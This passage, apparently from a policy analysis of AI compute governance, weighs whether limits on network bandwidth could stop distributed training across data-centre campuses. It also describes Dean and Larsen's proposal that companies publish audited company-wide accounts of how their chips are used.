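The link in Epoch AI's example is 240,000 times as fast as Core Automation's. At one terabit per second, sending the gradient in Epoch AI's example would take about 19 minutes, while calculating each batch takes under 5 seconds. A moderate limit on link speed would stop a company from training an enormous model across campuses with exact synchronisation, but it would do little against low-communication methods, which someone trying to avoid detection would be more likely to choose.

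A much lower limit would start to interfere with permitted work. If all 50,000 chips at one campus served users and each generated 1,000 tokens a second, the campus would send out 1.6 gigabits of text per second, at about 4 bytes per token. The simulated DiLoCo run needs less than three times that bandwidth. A limit low enough to stop that run would leave little room for text traffic to grow, and none for a popular video service.

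Reinforcement learning is even harder to restrict this way, because the chips that generate attempts send back only text. A verifier could look for sites that receive updated models unusually often, but that would require identifying the traffic as well as measuring its volume.

A traffic limit could still make a run more expensive, but Epoch AI's estimate of DiLoCo's quality penalty implies that three campuses would need about 24% more compute to match one, far less than a hundredfold increase. Harack and colleagues also assume that decentralised training loses little efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with relying on slow links to stop it. Low-communication methods have advanced considerably since 2024, so traffic limits are probably more useful for forcing developers to declare fast connections than for preventing large runs.

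### Accounting for a whole company's compute

Another approach is to account for how a company used all its chips, regardless of site. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this as part of a plan to slow AI development. Companies would shift computing power from making models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers, and publish figures that outsiders could check.

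The accounting would work like this:

1. The company logs all its computing jobs in one database. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. Research entries also include the code and data, with pointers to any other jobs they started.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It then sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much capacity was idle.
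3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of projects that it says don't improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear.
4. An independent auditor checks the published account.

In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute before the slowdown to 20% during it, when 51% goes to serving customers. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Otherwise a company could meet its target by relabelling projects.

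For the three campuses, the log would record 216 million chip-hours of training out of 360 million. These figures would be the same if the company moved part of the run from A to B or divided it among ten campuses. The pointers between research jobs could also help an auditor reconstruct a split run. Company-wide accounting therefore suits distributed training better than a separate report from every site.

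However, the total is only as complete as the company's log. If the company leaves C out of it, the percentages for A and B will still add up to 100%. An auditor would need independent evidence of how many chips the company owned or rented, such as a chip registry, purchase records or cloud bills. Ansari rates cloud billing records as usable now, but they don't cover chips in a company's own data centres.

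If several companies trained one model together, an auditor would also need a common identifier for the run to add up their shares.

Dean and Larsen want companies to start by including the account in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. They recommend moving it as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because executives would want to be sure of figures they could be liable for.

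They consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that more demanding audits could reduce the error to about 6%, which would be enough to confirm a cut in capabilities research from 66% to 20%. But if the error is a share of total compute, then for a company with a million H100-equivalents it amounts to 60,000. In 100 days, those chips could complete a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above SB 53's threshold.

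An agreement between rival governments would need more detailed evidence than company-wide compute totals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that neither a model's total FLOP nor the split between training and serving would be enough to detect secret work. The system it proposes would record enough to identify each job. A national regulator that can question staff and fine executives might reasonably accept company-wide totals with a 6% error, at least until that system is available.
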